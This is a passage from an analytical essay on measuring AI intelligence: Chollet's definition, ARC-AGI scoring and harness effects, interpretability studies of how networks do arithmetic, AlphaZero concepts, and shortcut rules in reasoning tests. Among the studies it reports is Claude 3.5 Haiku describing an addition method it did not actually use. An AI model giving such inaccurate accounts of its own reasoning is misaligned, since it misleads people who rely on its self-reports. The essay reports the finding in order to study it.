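The same reasoning gives an awkward result for an exact duplicate of an experienced surgeon, memories included, assembled this morning. The duplicate operates as well as the original but has learned none of it, so its score for surgery is zero. Chollet can reply that both should be tested on tasks neither has learned, where they would score the same. That is reasonable, but it means the definition gives sensible results only for tasks that are new to the system. The definition also leaves out something people usually count as intelligence. A judge of seventy may pick up a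 new language more slowly than a student does, and still deal much better with a case unlike any she has heard. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet does not claim much more than this, since he writes that many definitions may be valid and that he wants one that is useful for research.

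Chollet's definition limits how much information a system may use, but not how the system processes it. This rules out methods that depend on stored answers or unlimited practice, but permits brute force. A program that found the right rule after three examples by trying a trillion candidates would do as well as a person who saw it at a glance. McCarthy's complaint that chess programs substitute enormous computation for understanding therefore does not apply under this definition. Chollet suggests that one could also account for computation, time, energy or risk, but he considered efficient use of information the most useful measure for research at the time.

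### A human starting point

Chollet does limit the scope to human tasks, rejecting Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds. He considers a human frame of reference necessary because human tasks are the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He doesn't think human intelligence is universal. People are good at judging by eye the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write, so they would score poorly on a test made of longest-route problems.

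He also wants tests to draw only on priors that people have from birth. He takes these from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that infants have four sets of built-in assumptions. They expect objects to hold together and keep existing, expect some things to act with goals, can compare and add small numbers, and have a basic sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside. He excludes words, arrows and chess pieces because people have to learn about them.

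This favours people over any machine that has to learn such assumptions from scratch, as Chollet accepts. He also wrote that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, because they would have an unfair advantage. Language models are hard to place under these rules. They may lack an infant's sense of space, but they have been trained on more text than anyone could read. The only practical safeguard is to make the tasks so unfamiliar that this training doesn't help.

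### From puzzles to games

Chollet's first attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private.

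*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) recounts the later history of the tests, which are maintained by the foundation Chollet co-founded. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, began to succeed. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

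The foundation came to believe that developers' models had, by accident or design, practised extensively on ARC-style puzzles. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results millions of times. In one check of Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that the test no longer controlled for experience in the way Chollet had intended, though it does not prove that Gemini had memorised any answers.

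The puzzles also provide a real example of systems reaching similar scores after very different amounts of training. The technology company Cognizant reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that a network with 75 million adjustable numbers, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took little more than four hours on one chip. Cognizant compares this score with those of far larger models trained on much of the internet. But the small network can only solve ARC puzzles, and its builders designed it around their format. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The network learned efficiently within a very narrow scope, and part of that efficiency came from the engineers' knowledge, which Chollet would count among its priors.

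ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and resemblance to existing video games. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, half of which are available for testing commercial models.

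The foundation scores players by the number of actions they take, which it treats as a measure of how much experience they needed. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency.

### How the scoring works

Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished by how many actions they used and takes the middle one as the human baseline. The score for the level is then:

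level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the foundation thought too generous. At 100 actions the formula gives 1%, but testers stop a system once it has used five times the human median, and an unfinished level scores nothing.

A system that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level. (The printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132%, but the foundation's explanation and *VISTA* (2026), a later study that uses the same measure, both give 115%.) In a game of five levels, the levels are weighted 1 to 5, for a total of 15, and the game's score can't exceed the share of levels completed. Because the score depends on efficiency and partial progress, it is not the percentage of games solved. A system that finishes the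 whole game but always takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first four levels and never solves the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. People's average score can still be well below 100%. Suppose five of ten people finish a level, in 8, 9, 10, 14 and 20 actions, and the baseline is 10. Their scores are 115%, 115%, 100%, 51% and 25%, the other five people score zero, and the average for all ten is about 41%.

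OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the actual human average at 48%, in a post that also gives results for the public games. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, who wrote the 29 July post, say they based the estimate on official gameplay logs but do not show the calculation. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its own models were doing badly at the time. Still, the scoring rules make a figure of that size unsurprising, and 48% on this test does not mean half of human ability.

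### From half a per cent to 99.9%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure is the best result at release, from the foundation's revised April paper. The last two come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes was still reporting those two scores on 28 October, in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

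With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that a leading model tends either to miss how a game works or, once it understands the game, to play about as efficiently as a person.

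Some of Astra's advantage may come from differences in how it and the human testers played. The testers received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly but no reason to use fewer moves. A person can easily try a move to see what happens, while a model with no limit on how long it can think before each move will naturally waste fewer moves.

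The comparison looks very different when measured in money or energy. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, against about $13 for each game a person attempted. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Computing prices and the energy a brain uses are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that people would still be far ahead if efficiency were measured by energy instead of actions.

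The visual format may also have held machines back. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, and people lost the efficiency advantage they had on the original games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, while people needed 47. The researchers call this a crude comparison, and text may favour a language model as much as pictures favour people. The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could play at least one game almost perfectly through the same interface when given a good strategy. This shows that the model could read the grid, but not that the format had no effect on its efficiency. A person playing from a printout of 4,096 colour codes would probably also use more moves.

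### The model or the whole system

Astra's two main scores came from the same model playing the same games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

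OpenAI had already found that the harness matters. Looking into Sol's low scores, Bigio and Sanders noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work the game out again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. For Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, but only 62.7% in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different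 harnesses.

The higher score may reflect the harness rather than the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges this difficulty, comparing giving a model credit for what it does with its harness to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may not be separable, and people don't use the bare model.

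How well the calculator comparison fits depends on what the harness adds. The foundation describes a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Researchers had built it with particular games in mind, so much of the intelligence on display was theirs, or in Chollet's terms, they had added priors. The foundation was right to keep such results off its official leaderboard. The same caution applies to *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a score for Opus 5 with its own harness. The foundation does not verify such results by default.

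A different harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Letting a model write and run programs is close to giving a person a computer, and ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no tools. But Astra wrote those programs itself after encountering the game, which shows an ability that using programs supplied in advance would not.

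The Provider Adapter lets the model remember what it was thinking a moment ago, as every human tester could, but supplies no strategies or calculator. Losing that memory is a good example of an auxiliary factor. A chess player made to forget her plans after each move, with only her own notes to guide her, would play worse, but nobody would take this as a measure of her skill at chess. The adapter therefore seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also tests whether a model can tell what will be worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under that condition too. That may be right, but many people with general intelligence might fail under the same condition.

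### Efficient at these games, or in general

OpenAI presented the 99.9% prominently. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model a step change both in solving novel environments and in "how efficiently it learns to do so". EconoTimes notes that this does not settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

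The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra qualifies. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it now adds that the games, unlike most of life, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Chollet was among those who reviewed the announcement before publication. In October, Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated his much harsher remark that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, but that remark came from an older podcast and was about the industry's reliance on language models, not about Astra.

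The foundation openly replaces its test whenever machines pass it. This may look like the habit that Chen and colleagues criticised in sceptics, but the foundation describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains between machines and people, and that gap can close. If designers could no longer find any kind of task that ordinary people learn more efficiently than machines, they could not make another test.

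Astra's result challenges the foundation's claim in April that language models' reasoning is tied to the knowledge they were trained on, while human reasoning is not. Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games from less experience of them than people needed. The foundation's claim can still hold only if Astra's training had already covered games like these, or if the claim is about less orderly domains. Outsiders cannot check the first possibility, because the score counts actions within a game and leaves out what the model knew beforehand, which is the half of Chollet's denominator that nobody has learned to measure.

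The games do provide some evidence about method. While playing, Astra kept notes in its own dense, algebra-like shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. Few people would play a simple game that way. The notes are only the visible part of its reasoning and may not reflect how it chose its moves, but the scoring did not require them to look human. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a quite different program, built without any neural network. It solves about 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Its score is low, but it shows that more than one kind of system can learn a rule from a handful of examples.

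## Non-human strategies that solve the problem in general

A machine that reaches right answers in a way no person would may have a real ability, or it may have a trick that has not failed yet. Millière and Rathkopf think critics are too quick to assume it is a trick, and call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism. They would ask instead whether the strategy is robust, meaning it keeps working when conditions change, and general, meaning it works across the whole range of the problem.

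When a machine uses an unfamiliar method, we know less about how it will perform on cases nobody has tried. That is a good reason to test it more widely, but not to rate it lower before testing.

### People as the yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition seems to be the only proper yardstick for language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that works through language and the models learned from human writing.

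They reply that it depends on how researchers use the yardstick. Research has to start from human abilities, but following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat these abilities as "investigative kinds", which researchers use to decide what to look for first, not as conditions that every mind must meet. For example, someone who had studied only mammals might start studying how fish breathe by looking for lungs. If she found gills instead, she should conclude that there is more than one way to breathe.

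They also argue that whether a machine has some ability must remain an empirical question. If the definition of an ability includes the material that produces it in people, a computer lacks the ability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. They therefore want researchers to compare people and machines by their algorithms, not their hardware.

This second reply works only against a critic who makes the material part of the definition. Another critic could make the human algorithm part of the definition, and say that only a system that carries digits from right to left can add. Whether a given machine carries digits would then still be an empirical question. But people add in different ways, and we say they can all add because they get the right total for whatever numbers they are given.

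### Adding by turning a dial

The clearest example of a general strategy that people don't use comes from very small networks trained on clock arithmetic, or modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 is 15 and the count restarts after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on such sums, using a clock with 113 hours (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). At first the networks only memorised the sums they had practised. Much later in training they began to get unseen sums right, a delayed change known as grokking.

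The researchers then examined the networks' weights and activity, and removed parts of the computation to see what broke. They found that the networks had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240 degrees. Adding them gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or three o'clock.

A network has no dial to turn. It stores an angle as two numbers, a cosine and a sine, which fix a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

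cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosine and sine of 210 degrees are about −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 240 degrees are −0.5 and about −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43, or 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75, or 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so a slight inaccuracy could produce the wrong answer. The networks deal with this by using several dials that turn at different speeds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight dials. Numbers that are neighbours on one dial are far apart on another, and only the right answer matches all the dials.

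The network's method for modular addition resembles counting hours round a clock face, but people don't multiply cosines to add hours. Whether the method is human-like therefore depends on how closely one compares the two. It is general either way, because the trigonometric identities it uses hold for every pair of angles. A network that computes them accurately will be right about sums it has never seen, and a mathematician can prove this without trying them all. However, a network trained only on such sums can do nothing else, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the technique elegant but specific to modular addition.

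*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later found the same idea in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives numbers as pictures and produces a picture of their sum. This generator also combined repeating patterns using trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier findings that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a mechanism other than rotation for the same task.

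Multiplication on a clock shows how easily people can mistake an unfamiliar method for a messy one. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to do it seemed to follow no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, the method looks tidy. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as engineers once did with tables of logarithms. On a seven-hour clock, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then the list repeats. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the seventh power, which is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3.

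### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, so they don't necessarily do it the same way as a network trained only on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

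Researchers found that some models represent a number by its place on a line, which tracks its size, and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of 2, 2 on the circle of 5, 7 on the circle of 10 and 17 on the circle of 100. Ordinary decimal notation is somewhat similar, because its last digit also repeats every ten numbers.

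To check that the models use these circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced part of its internal activity with the pattern their description predicted for a different number. The answer shifted towards the sum with the new number, almost as strongly as when they copied in the model's real activity for that number. They concluded that the model brings the two numbers together at the equals sign, combines them in its middle layers and reads off the answer in later ones. They could not isolate the combining step, where the model would have to apply the trigonometric identities, and noted that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in their small networks either. The circles are well established, but the exact calculation the model performs with them is still partly conjecture.

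Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates that the total is near 92, while another computes from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the total ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

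When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this procedure in the path that produced the answer. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. Asking a model how it solved a problem is therefore a poor way to find out. The sum is still correct, and a child who had picked up a quick way of adding might also recite the school method when a teacher asked.

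The parallel paths and school arithmetic both rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums. In the two-path method, the last digit settles the answer only if the rough estimate is within about 5 of the true total. That is easy for 36 + 59, but for 36,214 + 59,871 the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in 20,000. The carrying taught in school needs no estimate and works for numbers of any length. A model could handle long numbers by splitting them up or writing out its steps, but the two-path method alone would fail once the numbers were long enough. This criticism is fair because it concerns which sums the method can handle, and it would apply equally to a person who added that way.

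Lindsey and colleagues' findings also call for some caution. The researchers trace computations in a simplified substitute for the model, then check the results by altering the real one. They say tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

### One method or a bag of rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of similar models, gives a less orderly picture. The researchers examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models while the models added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. In the Llama model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the correct answers. They could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules.

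For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly boosts every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem. No single neuron identifies 158, but their combined effect boosts it the most. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on problems that the rule covered than on others. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

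The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a rule of thumb in one account and belongs to the circle of 2 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating patterns are part of the mechanism, but not that they are all of it. The accounts mainly disagree about how the neurons combine. Each rule in a bag contributes to the answer separately, whereas neurons that belong to the same circle in the rotation method have to work together to produce the correct position on it.

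Three kinds of evidence could help decide between the accounts. Researchers could check the combining step directly to see whether neurons for the same circle jointly point to the right place. They could examine errors, since a bag of rules should fail in patches where its rules are weak, while an inaccurate rotation should tend to confuse numbers close together on a circle. They could also test whether the same machinery works on problems that don't look like sums.

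Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August, and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have answered by rotating round it.

The researchers confirmed this by transplanting activity from one problem into another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a different question about months, and activity from the August question made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. They traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to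 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle, and each group's combined output points to the correct position. The rotation account predicts this at the step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the neurons also multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other, as the trigonometric identities require. These findings are good evidence that addition in this model relies on an organised mechanism rather than a loose collection of rules.

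This evidence does not settle the question for other models or operations. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals about ten times their natural strength to change the model's answers by moving it around the circles, which suggests that they had not found everything that matters. They also did not establish how the model turns 14 into February. Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's description worked less well for these operations than for addition. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows how much can depend on the analyst's choice of description.

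Even if the bag account were right, the models could still be able to do arithmetic, because a large enough collection of rules could cover every case in some range. The evidence against the models' competence is the errors they make, whichever account of the mechanism is true.

### Moves that people had not considered

Go and chess are better places than addition to look for strategies that improve on ours, because people already have a method for addition that always works. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally avoided playing at that stage. Professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games to estimate how likely a person was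 to choose a given move, and it put this one at about 1 in 10,000. The stone proved useful later, and AlphaGo won the game and the match, which ended 4–1.

The move AlphaGo chose, famous as an example of inhuman thinking, was stranger than the method that produced it. A network proposed promising moves and a search tried them out, and strong players also consider a few candidates and read ahead. One good move doesn't show a general ability, since a weak player sometimes finds a brilliant one. AlphaGo's four wins in five games are better evidence, although people have since beaten strong Go programs with odd tactics.

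Expert opinion was a poor guide to AlphaGo's move because it rested on centuries of human games that had rarely tested such moves. Judges who scored AlphaGo on whether its moves looked right would have marked it down for one of its best. The rules of Go also allowed them to judge the move by playing on and seeing who won.

A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone by playing against itself. It had no human games to copy, so some of its chess knowledge might be new to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract and teach such knowledge, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

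The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To select new concepts, they kept patterns that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. To select teachable ones, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

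Finally, the researchers recruited four top grandmasters, who first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of those puzzles, and then tried new ones. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no verbal explanation of the concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

With only four players, practice or chance could explain the improvement. If each player were as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The results also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had used the second filter to discard whatever another network could not learn from examples. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn some strategies they have never used. If so, people may call a method "non-human" mainly because no one has played that way, even though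 they could learn it.

### Testing for generality

Millière and Rathkopf's standard is useful only when somebody turns it into tests. The most obvious test is to try inputs that the system has not seen. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical setup for the clock with 113 hours. The system trains on a random 30% (about 3,830) of the 12,769 possible sums and is tested on the other 8,939. A lookup table of the training sums that guessed randomly on the rest would get only about 79 of the test sums right.

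Random selection can still make this test too easy. A table with one extra rule, that the order of the numbers does not matter, would get about 30% of the unseen sums right, because it would often have stored 8 + 7 when tested on 7 + 8. Testers can prevent this by keeping both orders of each test sum out of training. They can also hold back a whole range, such as every sum with a number above 90, to test whether the method works beyond the range it was trained on.

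A tester can also present the same problem in a different form. Llama's adding mechanism works for months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the part that handles 6 + 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations and in academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the signal for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

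Such tests can also reveal a limit that the first wording concealed. Feucht and colleagues were surprised that Llama, which usually gets the weekday or the hour right, could not do the corresponding clock arithmetic when asked explicitly. It was also less reliable on calendar questions when the date passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. In many of its wrong answers about months, the model had computed the correct sum but failed to convert it into a month, an error that a tester who looked only at the answers might have mistaken for an inability to add.

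Finally, a tester can check whether the system can use the skill as part of a larger task. Claude 3.5 Haiku can work out 4 + 5 and then multiply the result by 3 without giving 9 as its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's adding features normally push it to answer 9, but when the context shows that there is more to do, they also supply the sum to the next step. The small clock network cannot do this because adding is its only skill.

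The most important test for general intelligence is whether a system can also solve other kinds of problems. A strategy can work across every case of one problem even if the machine using it can do nothing else. AlphaZero could play well in chess positions that nobody had seen before, but researchers had to train it again for each variant with slightly different rules.

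## Shortcuts and loopholes: high scores without the ability

People who care only about results still have a reason to ask how a machine gets them. A test covers a small sample of the cases that matter, and a machine can do well on it by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test but stops working when incidental features change. For example, a student might notice that the longest option on a multiple-choice test is usually the correct one. She can score as well as a student who knows the subject, but her marks will fall if a different examiner writes a test without that pattern.

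### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as inside versus outside or same versus different. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 ideas. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the puzzles right when it received the grids as text and could run code. People got 73% right on their first attempt.

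Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report those two figures in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the rule and the answer on 480 test grids. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples but missed the idea, and those that did not fit the examples. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed finding the least frequent values and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

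About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for nearly a fifth of people's correct answers. Excluding those answers raises the figure to about 9%.

A critic of mechanistic chauvinism will ask what is wrong with an unintended rule, if it works. The published percentages make it possible to calculate how often each kind of rule led to the right answer:

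| Model | Right answers with the intended rule | Right answers with an unintended rule that fitted the examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Unintended rules failed far more often than intended ones, although some of the gap may arise because hard puzzles lead to both odd rules and wrong answers. Several rules can also fit the same few examples, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with either 10 or 58, and the designers choose which rule determines the correct answer. The test therefore partly penalises solvers for not finding the designers' rule natural.

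That defence does not cover rules based on the colour numbers, which are arbitrary labels. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#" and gave the public ARC puzzles to a newer model, GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1 its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. They concluded that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder for the model to process, but a solver that relied only on the spatial rule should not have lost so much.

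The rule a model states may not be the method it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it had done the addition another way. Beger and colleagues found that the answer agreed with the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked, but this doesn't show that the rule produced the answer. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so the models often had no settled approach to a puzzle.

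A later study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), asks models for more answers instead of explanations. It tests eight reasoning models that anyone can download on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

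If the model had always either grasped a rule fully or missed it completely, those last two percentages would be the same. If it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these extremes, as one would expect if the model often grasps only part of a rule. A test with one grid per puzzle would not have shown this.

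A lack of examples may be one cause. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It fully solved 2% of them with three examples of each, and 58% with 24. The larger models were also doing more than matching surface patterns. Inside Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when the grids looked different. The researchers have not yet tested whether the model uses this information when it answers.

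### Defining an idea and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly usually assumes the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption is reasonable for people but may not be for machines. People misunderstand an idea in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

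Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that people can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. If machines can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a machine can answer all the keystone questions and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

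"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing examples of it, and equally often at editing them. It was wrong about 28% of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

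These figures should be compared with human scores, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a comparison group. They list mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, yet many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. A second experiment depends less on such a comparison. The researchers asked models to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate session which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is equivalent to guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.03. This kind of self-contradiction was therefore not a fixed trait of language models, even in 2025.

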